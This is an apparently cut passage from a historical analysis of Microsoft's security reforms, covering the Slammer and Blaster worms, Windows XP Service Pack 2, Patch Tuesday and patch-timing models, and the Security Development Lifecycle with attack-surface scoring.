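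| Outside researchers | Reward them; let an independent body evaluate their findings | Microsoft held a conference with researchers in 2005 and has paid rewards since 2011, but still judges reports itself |

Microsoft did best on the requests it could carry out inside its own products and worst on those that would have broken customers' existing software or given outsiders some control. The tests are uneven, and despite the title, most check what Microsoft did rather than whether customers suffered fewer attacks. The advice to postpone automatic updates looks wrong in hindsight. Schneier and Shostack reasonably feared faulty patches and attackers who might hijack the update system, but Code Red had just shown how many owners left a known hole open for weeks.

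A year after the memo, Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, believed that Gates and Mundie were serious but that marketing still dominated the company. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), he complained that Microsoft had released its update service for companies without auditing and planned to add it only with the next version of Windows. "Sounds like [they're] putting features over security to me!" he said. According to the same article, Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, against 60 in 2001 and 100 in 2000. These figures are almost no use for judging the push, because the main product to come out of it had not shipped yet. Cooper also warned that Microsoft fixed some vulnerabilities without issuing a bulletin.

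*Musings*, a later column by Farrow, says of the 2002 shutdown that "It didn't work", because administrators still had to install patches all the time. Farrow is right by Gates's own standard, which was software so secure that customers never worry about it. But we can't tell from his argument how many more flaws there would have been without the push, and he accepts that some things got better and that worms slowed down.

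### Why Microsoft changed

The worms are the best-supported explanation for Trustworthy Computing. Lipner told Stevenson that the October programme was a short-term response to Code Red and Nimda, and that Trustworthy Computing came in large part from asking how to get ahead of such attacks. Howard thinks the worms also led the compiler team to add more automatic defences. Both accounts come from Microsoft employees who were proud of the outcome, but the dates support them. The runtime team stopped work within weeks of Nimda and before the flaw in Windows XP became public, so that flaw can at most have strengthened a case that insiders were already making.

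Worms alone don't explain why it happened in 2001, because Melissa and LoveBug had already spread through Microsoft's email software without causing anything like the push. One difference was that Code Red and Nimda hit the servers of companies, whose managers could threaten to buy elsewhere. Lipner remembered "a lot of customer upset", and Howard wrote that some customers reconsidered using IIS. *At last! New security measures from Microsoft* (Vamosi, 2001) suggested that the October programme was also meant to keep customers. Netcraft's surveys showed that few left, but Microsoft could not have known that in October.

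The .NET strategy was the other difference, and Gates gave it more space in the memo than he gave the worms. Microsoft hoped to sell services over the internet, some of which would hold customers' personal data. Subscribers could stop paying if flaws appeared, while people who bought a copy of Windows had already paid. Mundie told eWeek that without trust people would not buy or subscribe, "and that'll be the end". This motive made Microsoft's promise more believable, because the company now stood to lose money if it neglected security, although The Register's writer treated the motive as discreditable. The memo was also partly a sales pitch for .NET, so Gates's frequent mentions of it may exaggerate its importance.

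There is little evidence that competition from Linux helped prompt the security push. Linux was a cheap alternative for companies unhappy with Windows servers, but Gates mentions it only as one of several systems with weekly reports of flaws. Howard, Lipner and Mundie leave it out of their accounts, but they had little reason to credit a competitor, so the omission doesn't rule out its influence.

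Gates mentioned the September 2001 attacks as a reminder that airlines and computer systems both need protection. Lipner recalled that everybody was aware of the attacks and of the fear of more cyber-attacks. The attacks probably made it easier to get the plan approved, but neither man describes the decision as depending on them.

Fear of regulation is harder to establish as a motive. In the month of the memo, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to state attorneys general about Microsoft's Passport and .NET services. The complaint may help explain why Gates gave privacy so much space in the memo, but it had little to do with buffer overflows. When eWeek asked Mundie whether the law might one day treat software like cars or buildings, he called it "certainly a risk" and said it would slow innovation. The question was about the next 10 to 20 years, so his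 answer is poor evidence of what motivated the company in 2001.

An order from the top was probably necessary, because the Secure Windows Initiative could not have made any team stop work. Howard later argued in Microsoft's technical magazine that a large software company makes big changes only when the boss says so.

Microsoft could also afford to stop. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, compared the $100 million with a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion. The delay itself cost little because most Windows customers depended on applications written for Windows and would wait. Windows XP had gone on sale three months before the push, so the halt held up a server product and some service packs while the desktop version kept selling. Lipner had expected the new server late in 2002, and it came out in April 2003. Anderson's argument for shipping early applies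 to a company still competing for a market, and Microsoft had won the desktop operating system market years earlier. It had not won with .NET, which was competing with Sun's Java, yet the runtime team had been the first to stop.

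## 2003 to 2004: Slammer, Blaster and Windows XP Service Pack 2

On 25 January 2003, a year and ten days after the Gates memo, a worm called Slammer (or Sapphire) infected most of the vulnerable copies of Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, in about ten minutes. The SQL Server team had been through a security push in 2002. In July of that year an outside researcher, David Litchfield, found the buffer overflow that Slammer later exploited, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Owners had about six months to install it, but some did not know they needed to, because other companies had built a small version of SQL Server, called MSDE, into their products.

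### One packet

Slammer spread quickly because of the way it probed for victims, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before sending its four kilobytes of code, so its tasks spent most of their time waiting. Slammer exploited a flaw in a SQL Server service that accepted single packets without a connection being opened first. The worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information, so it fitted into one packet that served as both probe and infection. An infected machine never waited for a reply, and only the capacity of its internet link limited how fast it could send.

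A link of 100 megabits a second can carry about 31,000 Slammer packets a second. The fastest infected machine the researchers saw sent 26,000 a second, and the early average was around 4,000, compared with about 11 for Code Red. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 machines were vulnerable, a random probe had one chance in 57,000 of finding one. At 4,000 probes a second, each copy would find a victim about every 14 seconds, and the formula used for Code Red then gives a doubling time of 10 seconds. The researchers measured 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second. The small difference would be explained if somewhat more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable. Code Red's doubling time is usually given as 37 minutes.

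Within three minutes Slammer was sending 55 million probes a second across the internet, and its copies were competing for bandwidth. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. Researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a lower bound because the worm's author had made two mistakes in the random-number generator, so each copy cycled through only part of the internet and many never probed the networks the researchers were watching.

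Many network operators blocked the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved congestion but protected almost no machines, because the worm had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. The worm was also easy to block because little essential traffic used the same port. Blocking a worm that spread through the port used for web traffic would have blocked the web too.

Slammer contained no destructive code. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to infected machines that flooded their own organisations' networks. Part of Bank of America's cash-machine network failed, as did data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The paper concludes that no administrator could respond to a worm this fast, and that defences would have to be automatic. It also warns that uncommon software was no longer safe, because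 a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

### Blaster and Sasser

Slammer hit database servers, but the next big worm, Blaster, attacked ordinary PCs. It spread through remote procedure call (RPC), a Windows service that lets a program on one computer run a function on another. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced and patched a buffer overflow in RPC that a group called Last Stage of Delirium had found. According to eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move*, the flaw was in every current version of Windows except ME. That included Windows Server 2003, the main product of the security push, which had been on sale for less than three months.

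A working exploit appeared on a public mailing list ten days later. Attackers added it to widely used tools, which SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* says were in use for over two weeks before the worm. Blaster, which contained a copy of the published exploit, arrived on 11 August, 26 days after the patch. Each copy chose a starting address and worked upwards, 20 addresses at a time. It guessed whether the target ran Windows XP or Windows 2000, sent the matching overflow to port 135, and used the back door this opened to make the victim download the worm. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes.

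Home users were among the main victims. They had no administrator to install the patch, and Marty Lindner of CERT told eWeek that many could not get enough bandwidth to go online and download it. Blaster also contained code to make infected machines flood windowsupdate.com on 16 August, though Windows normally fetched its updates from a different address.

Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each on recovery over five weeks. After Code Red and Slammer, administrators had tended to accept some blame for not patching, but eWeek's *Users Blast Microsoft Over Worm Response* reports that many now blamed Microsoft, citing problems with the Blaster patch, the suggested workaround and the company's handling of updates in general.

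Estimates of how many computers Blaster infected differ by a factor of more than 100.

| Estimate | Basis | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 106,000 | Addresses that sent probes to an unused 1/256 of the internet | Busiest day, August 2003 |
| 208,000 | Addresses probing port 135, from firewall logs pooled by a service called DShield | Peak, August 2003 |
| 8 million | Computers that used Microsoft's patch and removal tool | January to early April 2004 |
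| 16 million | Computers that Microsoft found infected when they connected to Windows Update | January to early April 2004 |

HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004) repeats figures that Microsoft gave to CNET. The two network counts include only machines whose probes reached the wider internet. Lindner pointed out that the worm had trouble getting out of local networks, which made infections hard to count, and several computers could also share one address. Neither method detected any probes from almost 95 percent of the networks on the internet. Microsoft could identify infected computers directly, but only those that connected to Windows Update, and its count covers months in which the worm was still infecting new machines. The total was therefore probably in the millions, even if only a few hundred thousand infected machines were visible from outside on any one day.

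Sasser repeated the pattern in 2004. Microsoft disclosed a flaw in LSASS, the part of Windows that checks logins, on 13 April, and the worm appeared at the end of the month. iTnews' *Sasser worm dubbed MSBlast of 2004* (2004) gives one security company's early estimate of 500,000 to one million infections, and Microsoft's count of more than 150 million downloads of the patch. Many machines were still vulnerable despite that many downloads in under three weeks.

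### The monoculture argument

Six weeks after Blaster, seven security specialists, including Schneier and Dan Geer, published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so one worm can infect them all, just as one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that plants a single crop. Better code from Microsoft would not remove this risk, because any remaining flaw would still be in most of the world's computers. According to EDRi, a European digital-rights group, the specialists wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy, and wanted Microsoft to publish certain specifications.

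Blaster is good evidence for the argument for software diversity, because a single flaw affected nearly every version of Windows. Slammer is weaker evidence. If half the owners of SQL Server had used something else, the spread model implies that Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. It would have infected half as many machines, but it would still have finished spreading before anybody could react. The 75,000 machines it infected were also a tiny part of the internet, so a worm can spread fast even through software that is far from dominant. Diversity limits the damage one worm can do, but it gives each company more systems to patch and test.

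The replies dealt mostly with the report's authors and publisher. @stake, the security consultancy where Geer was chief technology officer, dismissed him. According to EDRi, the company said that he had released the report without its approval and that the report contradicted its views. A hostile article that reached the cryptography mailing list pointed out that the publisher, a trade association called the CCIA, counted several of Microsoft's fiercest competitors as members, including Sun and Oracle. Their membership is a good reason to check the report's claims, but it doesn't refute them. In *Monoculture on the Potomac*, Udell (2003) agreed with the thesis but found both the paper and the press coverage "strangely unsatisfactory". In CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer said that the risk was unchanged, although he felt that Microsoft's plans for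 its future products vindicated him.

### What Service Pack 2 changed

Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP as a free update in August 2004. The company's guide to the release, *Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Andersen and Abella, 2004), says it was intended to make XP harder to attack "even if the latest updates are not applied". This was a sensible response to worms that arrived within weeks of a patch. Microsoft also turned on many of the protections by default, and its *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break".

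The firewall made the most difference. Before Service Pack 2, many users had to run a wizard or search through the network settings to turn it on, and a lot of them found this too difficult. *Part 2* (Andersen and Abella, 2004), the networking part of the guide, says that a firewall on by default would have greatly reduced Blaster's impact, whether or not people had patched. Blaster needed to send an unsolicited message to port 135, and the firewall discards unsolicited messages. Service Pack 2 turned the firewall on for every connection, on upgraded machines as well as new ones, and closed a gap during startup when the network was running but the firewall was not.

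The firewall also blocked messages that customers wanted. Programs that wait for incoming connections stopped working until an administrator added them to a list of exceptions. Companies' standard tools for managing computers remotely failed with errors such as "The network path was not found" until someone opened a port on each machine.

Microsoft also reduced what an attacker could do through RPC if a message got past the firewall. Windows now rejected most remote calls from unidentified callers, so Blaster's anonymous request would probably have failed before it reached the flawed code. Microsoft exempted named pipes, a common route for RPC calls, because restricting them would have broken too much, so a worm that used them would have got past the new check. Microsoft also split the RPC service in two and ran the larger part with fewer privileges. It set minimum permissions for DCOM, which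 programs use to start and control one another through RPC. A standard copy of XP contained about 150 programs that DCOM could call, and administrators had had no practical way to override the weak settings in some of them. These changes broke business software that relied on anonymous calls or on ordinary users starting programs remotely.

Another change capped the number of unanswered connection attempts a machine could have open at once. An infected machine makes many such attempts because most of the random addresses it tries don't answer. The cap might have slowed Blaster but would not have slowed Slammer, which opened no connections. The guide mentions only port scanners and similar security tools as likely to be disrupted.

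To counter buffer overflows directly, Microsoft also recompiled the core Windows components for Service Pack 2 with its newest compiler, which included an improved version of the GS check. If the check had caught Blaster's overflow, the RPC service would have crashed instead of running the worm. Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003, which already had GS throughout, but this is weak evidence that GS stopped the worm, because Blaster contained attacks only for XP and Windows 2000.

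The second, data execution prevention (DEP), targeted attacks that place instructions in a buffer. Windows marks memory meant for data, and the processor does not run anything stored there. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) explains that before Service Pack 2, code could run even from memory that a program had requested only for reading and writing. DEP would have stopped Blaster's code on a PC that supported it, but Microsoft's *How to Configure Memory Protection in Windows XP SP2* notes that only certain processors did, and few PCs had one in 2004. Some legitimate programs also build instructions in data memory and crash under DEP, so Microsoft applied it by default only to Windows' own components.

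Service Pack 2 also pressed users to turn on automatic updates, and a new Security Center showed a computer's security status in one place. A computer with automatic updates on would have received the Blaster patch weeks before the worm appeared. Other changes, such as stricter handling of email attachments and web downloads, targeted different attacks.

Companies had to test their software against these changes, and Microsoft published a separate guide, the *Application Compatibility Testing and Mitigation Guide for Windows XP Service Pack 2*, to help them. The service pack also took many developers away from the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn. Longhorn reached consumers as Windows Vista only in January 2007, more than five years after XP. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the service pack, because Longhorn had other problems and its developers had to restart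 much of the work in 2004.

### Infections afterwards

The best figures on infections come from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which ran on hundreds of millions of computers from January 2005. In the first half of 2007, Microsoft found 60 percent fewer infections on Vista than on XP with Service Pack 2, and 91.5 percent fewer than on XP with no service pack. If Microsoft adjusted both figures for the number of computers running each version, they imply that XP computers with Service Pack 2 had roughly 79 percent fewer infections than those with no service pack.

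The service pack can't account for the whole difference. Matthew Braverman, who analysed the data at Microsoft, said in CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* that he "couldn't claim" it was the only reason. People who installed it were more likely to have automatic updates on, and perhaps less likely to open dangerous attachments. The same article reports that Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 also had their lowest infection rates on their newest service packs. Windows 2000 never got the new firewall, so part of the pattern must come from its ordinary fixes or from the kind of people who install service packs.

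Much of the malware that still infected XP machines with Service Pack 2 relied on tricking users. eWeek's *Microsoft* describes worms that spread through links in instant messages and email attachments, which a firewall does not stop. Older machines remained exposed to attacks like Blaster. Schneier's *Attack Trends* named the RPC interface that Blaster had used as one of the two targets his monitoring company saw attacked in volume around the end of 2004. In December 2005, Microsoft's tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, according to Naraine's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (2005).

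After Sasser, about four and a half years passed before another network worm, Conficker, spread through Windows on a similar scale. It had infected millions of machines by January 2009. Service Pack 2 was designed to hinder such worms, which may help explain the gap, but attackers had also changed their aims. Criminals who wanted to rent out hijacked computers or steal passwords had good reason to avoid a worm that would attract attention.

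## From October 2003: Patch Tuesday and how a fixed schedule works

On 9 October 2003, two months after Blaster, Steve Ballmer told Microsoft's business partners in New Orleans that the company would release security updates no more than once a month, except in emergencies. He said customers felt they had to "drop everything and deploy every patch at all times" (Naraine, *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*, 2003). *Patch as Patch Can* (Fisher, 2002) had described administrators who had to check hundreds or thousands of machines whenever news of a flaw came out. *Security Tops Priorities at Microsoft Partner Conference* (Redmondmag, 2003) names complaints and bad press as perhaps the biggest reason for Ballmer's plans, though he also worried that fear of attacks was putting customers off new technology.

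By 2003 Microsoft usually released patches on Wednesdays, including the one for the flaw that Blaster exploited, so the old schedule was less chaotic than Ballmer made it sound. But customers still could not tell whether a given Wednesday would bring no patches or some that they had to test urgently. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) credits senior leaders of its response centre with the idea of a predictable schedule, and Craig Gehre, a release manager, with the working rules.

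Ballmer also promised to make each round of patching easier. He admitted having 68 different patching systems was "a little extreme". Microsoft (2003) said by mid-2004 it would have only two installers for the Windows 2000 generation of products, let customers undo any new patch, and require 30 percent fewer restarts.

The first monthly release still came on a Wednesday, 15 October. eWeek's *Microsoft Delivers on Security Promises* (2003) reported that later ones would come on the second Tuesday of the month, a day people soon called Patch Tuesday. According to Wilcox (2018), in *Windows 10 update servicing cadence*, Microsoft chose Tuesday so that administrators would have Monday to deal with problems left over from the previous week, and the rest of the week after the release to test the updates, install them and repair whatever they break.

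### One flaw through the cycle

Suppose a researcher finds a buffer overflow in the Windows code that displays pictures and reports it privately to Microsoft. The response centre first tries to reproduce the problem, sometimes asking the researcher for more detail. Its staff then decide how serious it is, a step that led to "many a heated discussion", according to Microsoft's *A day in the life of a security bulletin* (2005).

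The rating determines whether a monthly release includes a fix for the flaw. Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018) explains that the centre compares every report with a written set of criteria, the bug bar, and aims to fix "critical" and "important" flaws in the monthly cycle. It usually fixes less severe flaws only in the next version of the product, so users of older versions may never get the fix. An overflow that lets an attacker use a malicious picture to take over a computer would almost certainly qualify for a monthly release.

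The product group now writes a correction. Meanwhile, security engineers look for variants, which are similar mistakes in the surrounding code, because other people will study the same code as soon as the update comes out. Microsoft (2005) warned in a set of slides that a variant found at this stage can send the update back to the start of testing. The slides list five supported versions of Internet Explorer and nine operating systems to consider, so testing was already laborious.

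MCPmag's *Microsoft Explains Silent Update* (2011) reports that Microsoft does not announce the variants it fixes or give them their own CVEs (public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities). This gives attackers fewer hints, but it also makes CVE counts understate how many flaws Microsoft fixes.

Once the update passes its tests, Microsoft holds it until the next release date. Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so an update that just misses one is delayed by that long. Microsoft then publishes the whole batch at 10 a.m. Pacific time. Home computers mostly install it automatically, while many companies test it first.

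Attackers can start comparing the old and new files that same morning. Ballmer said in 2003 that they used patches as blueprints. With a fixed date, they also knew when the next patches would arrive. Defenders compared the files too. eWeek reported that Immunity, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, soon had six exploits for the flaws Microsoft fixed on 14 November 2006.

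### Exploit Wednesday

The day after Patch Tuesday became known as "Exploit Wednesday". People used the name for attacks built from the new patches, and also for attacks deliberately timed to exploit zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit or that become public before the vendor has issued a fix. An attacker might hold a zero-day until just after Patch Tuesday to have a month before the next release. Schneier (2006), in *Zero-Day Microsoft PowerPoint Vulnerability*, presumed that one attack was timed for this reason. Attacking a few days before a release could also work, since Microsoft would have no time to include a fix, and SC Media's *2 minutes on…Hackers hit Patch Tuesday* describes exploits timed that way.

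Craig Schmugar of the security company McAfee looked for this tactic in the disclosure dates of 200 Windows zero-days. The seven days centred on Patch Tuesday are about 23 percent of a month, so about 23 percent of disclosures should fall there by chance. *Hackers don't time exploits for maximum impact, researcher says* (Keizer, 2007) gives the actual shares as 18 percent in 2005, 31 percent in 2006 and 24 percent in the first half of 2007. If the 200 flaws fell evenly across the period, the excess in 2006 was about six flaws, which could easily be luck. Among the most dangerous flaws, however, the 2006 share was 41 percent. Schmugar concluded that most attackers don't wait, because somebody else might find the flaw and get it patched first. He also cautioned that the dates are unreliable, because an attack can go on for weeks before anybody notices.

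Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* provides better evidence that attackers worked from patches. It covers flaws that let an attacker run code remotely and sorts them by when the first known exploit appeared. The 17 in the table is what remains of Microsoft's total of 70 for 2010.

| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after it | 42 | 6 |
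| More than 30 days after it | 11 | 1 |

In 2010, 60 percent of first exploits appeared in the month after the update, when attackers could study it. By 2013, most appeared before the update. Microsoft credits its mitigations and faster installation of updates for the overall fall, and thinks rising prices for secret exploits encouraged people to sell them before a patch reduced their value. The data begin in 2006, after the monthly schedule began, so they can't show whether it made customers safer.

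Public records don't help much either. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 59 vulnerabilities whose first recorded patch came after the first recorded exploitation. For 50 of them, the recorded exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

### Exceptions and later additions

Microsoft calls a release outside the schedule an out-of-band update. Wilcox says the company sets a high threshold for one, such as a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. In late December 2005, for example, attackers began using a flaw in how Windows handled WMF, an old picture format, and Microsoft released a fix before January's Patch Tuesday. Cherry (2006), in *Jan. 2006 Security Updates*, noted that Microsoft had patched the same format at least once before, which made him question how thoroughly the company reviewed its code. Every out-of-band update makes administrators interrupt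 their other work again, so the schedule is only useful if Microsoft rarely departs from it.

Microsoft added several things to make the monthly round easier or safer:

- From late 2004 it told the public three working days ahead how many bulletins to expect and which products they covered. It limited this service to paying customers in 2015.
- In 2008 it started the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives security companies technical details before the release so that their products can recognise attacks on the day. The details are also useful to attackers, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking them.
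- The Exploitability Index, also from 2008, estimates how likely it is that somebody will release a working exploit within 30 days. The older severity ratings assume that every exploit works, so they give less help in deciding what to install first.
- Windows 10, released in 2015, made updates cumulative, so that each one contains all the earlier fixes. Microsoft wanted to avoid a mixture of partly patched machines, which are harder to keep reliable. Customers lost the ability to refuse one faulty fix and keep the rest.
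- Hotpatching changes a program in memory while it runs, so the computer does not have to restart. Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* reports that it is now on by default on supported systems, and that Microsoft advises companies to defer updates by fewer than three days.

Microsoft can also test ordinary fixes more openly than security fixes. It offers ordinary fixes as optional previews two or three weeks before the next Patch Tuesday. A preview of a security fix would reveal the flaw, so Microsoft relies on a small group of outside testers who keep it confidential, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a security update* (2022).

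### How long to wait

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each round of updates costs a company a fixed amount *F* in planning, testing and restarts. Flaws arrive at a rate of *r* per day, and each one costs *c* for every day it waits for a fix, mostly as a risk of attack. If a round takes place every *T* days, the fixed cost comes to *F*/*T* per day. Each flaw waits *T*/2 days on average, so about *rT*/2 flaws are waiting at any time. Therefore

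cost per day = F/T + rcT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2F/(rc))

If a round costs a company $9,000, one flaw arrives every five days (*r* = 0.2), and each flaw costs $100 per day of waiting, the best interval is √(18,000/20), or 30 days, and the total cost is $600 a day. Weekly rounds would cost about $1,360 a day, and rounds every 90 days would cost $1,000 a day. Smaller departures from 30 days matter less, since rounds every 20 or 45 days would each cost $650 a day. With ten times as many flaws, the best interval would be about nine and a half days.

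The numbers are imaginary, and the model leaves out several things. The most important is that a flaw known only to its finder and Microsoft is much less harmful to leave unpatched than one that attackers are using. This difference is the main justification for both batching and the out-of-band exception. But Microsoft can't be sure which flaws are secret. Security researcher Tudor Dumitraș and his colleagues studied 18 zero-day attacks using data from 11 million computers and found that the attacks lasted a median of eight months.

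Larger batches also take more work to test. If the work grows in proportion to the number of fixes, the best interval stays the same, because the company tests the same number of fixes per year whatever the interval. If large batches are disproportionately hard to test, perhaps because it takes longer to find which of 80 fixes broke a program, the best interval is shorter.

The model also excludes any harm a flaw causes after its patch is released, which is when Blaster spread. If a schedule leads customers to install updates sooner, that could justify a longer wait for the patch.

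### Research on patch timing

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied the customer's side of this a year before Patch Tuesday. They argued that an administrator who delays is often making a rational choice. A new patch may be faulty, but the chance that it contains an undiscovered fault falls as other people try it. The chance of a break-in rises over the same period. The administrator should install the patch at the first time *t* when

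p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

Here *p_fail* is the chance that the patch causes a failure, *e_recover* is the cost of recovering from one, and *e_patch* is the cost of installing the patch. *p_breach* and *e_breach* are the chance and cost of a break-in.

To estimate *p_fail*, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18 percent). Half of the problems came to light within about 17 days. New problems appeared noticeably less often after 10 days and less often again after 30, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those points.

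This was reasonable advice for servers that few people attacked, but it rested on only 20 faulty patches, and the researchers could not measure the risk of a break-in, which varies from site to site. An administrator who waited 10 days in the summer of 2003 would have been safe from Blaster, which arrived on day 26, but one who waited 30 days would not. Beattie and colleagues also admit that the advice would work much less well if everybody followed it, because nobody would try the patches early.

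*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models the vendor and the customer as players in a game. The vendor chooses how often to release patches, and the customer, knowing this, chooses how often to install them. Their combined losses are smallest when the two cycles match, but the cycles may not match because each side looks after its own costs. The paper shows that the vendor can correct this by paying part of the customer's patching costs. Making the vendor liable for damage does not work on its own unless the cycles already match. The result supports Ballmer's promises of fewer restarts and simpler installers, which moved some of the work of patching from customers to Microsoft. However, it is theoretical and does not measure what any schedule achieved.

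A month's wait for a release is also short compared with how long many customers take to install it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) combined published estimates of how quickly people develop exploits, develop patches and install them. In its model, the share of systems open to attack through a given flaw peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year. Speeding up installation helps much more than writing patches faster.

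### Other vendors' schedules

Oracle, whose databases many large companies depend on, adopted a quarterly schedule in January 2005. Stopping a central database can stop the whole business, so *F* is high and the model gives a longer interval, though customers may then wait three months for a fix to a serious flaw. Adobe began quarterly updates for its PDF programs in 2009 and released them on Patch Tuesdays. It moved Flash Player, its software for web video and animation, to the same day in 2012. SAP, whose software runs companies' accounts and supply chains, has released patches on the second Tuesday of each month since 2010.

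*To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) attributes this alignment to Microsoft's size and dominance. A shared date lets administrators plan one round of testing for several vendors, but they also have more to install at once and may struggle to tell which vendor's update caused a problem.

Browsers took the opposite approach. Google's Chrome has installed its own updates in the background since 2008, so each round takes almost no effort for most users. A browser is also exposed to every website its user visits. With a low *F* and a high *c*, the best interval is short. Google also had a commercial reason to criticise monthly patching. In 2010 it released a comic video about Patch Tuesday to win over IT staff, as Weintraub (2010) reported in *Google punks Microsoft Patch Tuesday*.

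Chrome is built mostly from open-source code, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it, which makes waiting riskier. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with public fixes on GitHub. In 97.1 percent of cases, the fix was public before the CVE was published, by a median of 18 days. *Aftershock* (2026) found a similar problem in Android, which takes fixes from the open-source Linux kernel and passes them on in monthly releases. Of 201 cases in which the researchers could measure the delay, 39 percent were still unpatched 30 days after the fix became public. Google shortened the gap for Chrome by moving to weekly security updates in 2023.

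Cloud services don't need a Patch Tuesday because the provider runs the servers. Microsoft leaves its online services out of the monthly release when customers have nothing to install. The provider can try a fix on a few machines, watch for problems and then apply it to the rest. But customers can't test the change first or postpone it. Continuous updates to customers' own machines are also risky if the vendor doesn't roll them out gradually. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

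## From 2004: the Security Development Lifecycle step by step

A monthly schedule made fixes easier to install but did not reduce the number of flaws. The SDL was Microsoft's main attempt to do that. During the security pushes of 2002, products were already nearly finished, so product groups had crammed work that belonged at several stages of development into a few months. The SDL spread this work over a product's whole life. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how it worked. In November 2005, Microsoft announced that the first products to go through the complete process were Visual Studio 2005, SQL Server 2005 and a test version of BizTalk Server 2006.

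Lipner and Howard name four principles. "Secure by design" means that engineers plan and write software to resist attack. "Secure by default" is the rule behind the cautious settings of Windows Server 2003. "Secure in deployment" means that customers get tools and instructions for running the product safely, and updates that are easy to install. "Communications" means telling customers openly about flaws and how to protect themselves.

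The two authors think design and defaults bring the most security. Code Red supports this view, since the other two principles help only if customers act, and many owners of infected machines did not. Microsoft's *Introduction* to its 2012 guide to the SDL gives the rule that a feature should be off by default if fewer than 80 percent of users need it. Microsoft admits that this share is often hard to measure and suggests asking whether the feature serves one of the product's main uses.

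### Requirements and design

The example here is an invented server program that a company's staff use to book meeting rooms. It accepts requests over the network, reads calendar files attached to them, and has a web page for bookings and a feature for remote administration. The phases are Lipner and Howard's, and most of the detailed rules come from the 2012 guide.

The team starts with a short questionnaire to find out whether the SDL applies. The SDL does apply, because companies will use the program and it connects to a network. The central security team then assigns a security advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The advisor reviews the team's plans, tells the team which security milestones it must reach, and warns the team's managers if the work falls behind.

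Next, the team and the advisor agree on a bug bar for the product, similar to the one the response centre applies to reported flaws. Microsoft's *Phase 1* allows a team to make the bar stricter but never to relax it, even when the release date is close. Otherwise, a manager could reclassify a serious bug as a minor one to ship on time. Every security bug goes into a database with its rating, and Microsoft recommends recording its cause and effect too. A risk assessment lists the parts of the product that need threat models, design reviews, or penetration testing by people outside the team. If the team buys code from another company, the contract must require proof that the supplier met a list of SDL rules.

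In the design phase, the team models the threats to each component. At least one developer, one tester and one program manager must approve each threat model. The advisor reviews the design of the riskier parts.

Microsoft's *Phase 2* also rules out some designs. The booking server may not switch off the firewall or quietly open a port in it while running. It may create a firewall rule for its web page and leave the rule disabled until an administrator wants it. The team must use approved encryption methods with keys of a minimum length rather than invent its own.

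### Measuring the attack surface

The guide recommends that the team record the attack surface of its product twice, once with default settings and once with everything turned on. In 2003 Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, had proposed a way to do this for Windows. They count 20 kinds of feature that attackers often use, such as open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic), running services and guest accounts. Each instance gets a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights:

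score = Σ (weight of each instance)

Some weights depend on privileges. A service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs as an administrator. An account counts 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is a guest account.

In the first design of the booking server, both services start automatically with administrator privileges. The team then leaves the web page uninstalled, stops remote administration from starting automatically, gives both services restricted accounts, deletes the guest account and protects a shared folder. The table applies the paper's weights to the three configurations.

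| Feature | Weight | First design | New default | Everything on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sockets | 1.0 | 3 (3.0) | 1 (1.0) | 3 (3.0) |
| Services started by default as administrator | 2.1 | 2 (4.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Services started by default, restricted | 1.2 | 0 | 1 (1.2) | 2 (2.4) |
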